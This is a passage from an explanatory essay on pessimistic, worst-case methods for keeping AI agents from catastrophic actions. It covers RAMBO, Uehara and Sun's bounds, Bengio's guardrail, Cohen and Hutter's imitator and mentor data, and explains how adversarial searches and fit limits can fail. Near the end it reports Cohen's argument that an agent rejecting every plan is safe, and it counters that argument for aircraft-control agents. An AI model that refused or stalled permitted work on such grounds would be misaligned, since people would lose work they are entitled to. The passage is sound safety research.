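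Their other bound does not assume independent data, an assumption that an agent's own choices violate. It is the highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis whose weight passes the same kind of threshold α that the pessimistic imitator uses. By the martingale argument behind Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the true hypothesis always keeps at least a share ε of its prior weight with probability 1 − ε. So if α is ε times that prior weight, then with that probability the true hypothesis stays in the set and the bound holds at every step.

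For ε = 5% and a true hypothesis with prior weight 0.1, such as world C, α has to be 0.005. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million, α would have to be one in twenty million, and the guardrail would have to take very many alarming hypotheses into account. Nobody knows the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so the designer has to guess it.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the guardrail can compute the posterior exactly. They leave open how to estimate it tractably and how to search efficiently for the cautious hypothesis. Adversarial training is a natural candidate for the search, but the difficulties with RAMBO concern that same step.

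### What can go wrong

A search can fail without any sign. If training ends with a model in which red is worth 0.8, the lowest value in the set is at most 0.8, but it could be 0. Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires the true minimum, and an adversary that stops early gives the agent an overestimate. RAMBO's adversary also relies on the agent's own value network to determine which outcomes are bad, so it won't search for disastrous outcomes that the network wrongly rates highly.

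For the same reason, RAMBO's benchmark gains are limited evidence that its models represent real dangers. Its rollouts last two or five steps, and Sims and colleagues found runaway values with rollouts this short even when the dynamics were perfect. An adversary that lowers values outside the data would therefore help even if the dangers it modeled were unrealistic.

Setting the fit limit is also difficult. For the total variation version, Uehara and Sun set ξ = c₁·ln(c₂|M|/δ)/n but do not give the constants. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^3,200,000 possible settings, so ln|M| is about 2.2 million. With a million recorded steps and c₁ = 1, ξ is at least 2.2. A squared total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this limit would admit every model in the class. Because the formula is a worst-case count, a tighter limit can work in practice, but the formula gives a designer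 no way to choose one.

Chen and colleagues derive a limit for the Gaussian networks that most of these methods use. The limit grows with the ratio of distinct state-action pairs to total steps in the data. On a robot with continuous sensors, nearly every pair is distinct, so the ratio stays near 1 however much data is collected. The formula also assumes that each pair appears many times, which is not true of such data.

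The choice of distance also affects which models count as plausible. Suppose 1% of 100,000 recorded presses are blue and all the blue ones were harmless. An average-error limit of ξ = 0.01 still allows a model that predicts ruin from every blue press, because being completely wrong on 1% of the data gives an average error of 0.01. A likelihood limit of ζ = 0.01 nats per step rules out even a model that gives each blue press a 99% chance of ruin, because each harmless one adds 4.6 nats, which averages to 0.046 nats per step over the whole dataset.

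The network class may also be unable to express the danger. Without the input z, the small network cannot represent world C, so no search will find it. Similarly, a model that predicts the next state from only the current state and action cannot represent a danger that depends on earlier events unless the state records them.

More expressive models cause the opposite problem. A model with memory can fit every past press and still predict that the next green press will end all reward. If the set contains both that model and world C, both buttons have a worst-case value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Uehara and Sun largely avoid this problem because their models have no memory, so many harmless green presses in a state are strong evidence about the next one. This restriction keeps their agent active, but it also prevents the models from representing dangers that depend on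 history.

Cohen accepts that an adversary with a plausible disaster for every action would paralyse the agent. A penalty on complexity can exclude far-fetched threats, such as his example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, if the designer keeps the limit tight. But a limit loose enough to admit a catastrophe that takes ten bits to describe also admits every false alarm of the same length that the data have not refuted. Cohen and colleagues' result on novel events implies that some simple event that has never happened is always likely to be available to the adversary.

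One of his replies is to add data from a mentor. Each time the mentor takes a ferry on a Tuesday and nothing bad follows, the adversary must fit that result or incur a higher loss. Cohen and Hutter also use mentor data to keep their ideal agent from falling behind its mentor. The method works for any threat that somebody can safely test. For the red button, it works only if the mentor already knows whether red is safe.

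Another reply is to be pessimistic only about chosen questions. With a dataset of truths and lies, the adversary could manipulate only the answer to "Am I telling a lie right now?" while the agent uses ordinary averages for everything else. The agent would then lose little performance. But the designer has to name the question and collect examples of both answers, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers events that nobody has described. Having to name the question makes the method more like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, which also starts from a specified harm.

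Others doubt that worst-case training is the right aim. Ni and colleagues prove that when the data cover only poor actions, the policy that is best on average beats the policy that is best in the worst case, by a margin that depends on the data's quality. Uehara and Sun themselves offer an algorithm without explicit pessimism, which draws one posterior sample after another and improves the policy slightly in each. Its guarantee is an average over worlds drawn from the prior. In the toy case, that average gives world C a weight of only 10%, so an agent could do well by this standard and still press red.

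Cohen also argues that too much pessimism is safe, because an agent that rejects every plan does nothing catastrophic. This holds for a chatbot, which can stay silent, but an agent that controls an aircraft has no safe way to do nothing, so it needs a mentor who can take over in time.
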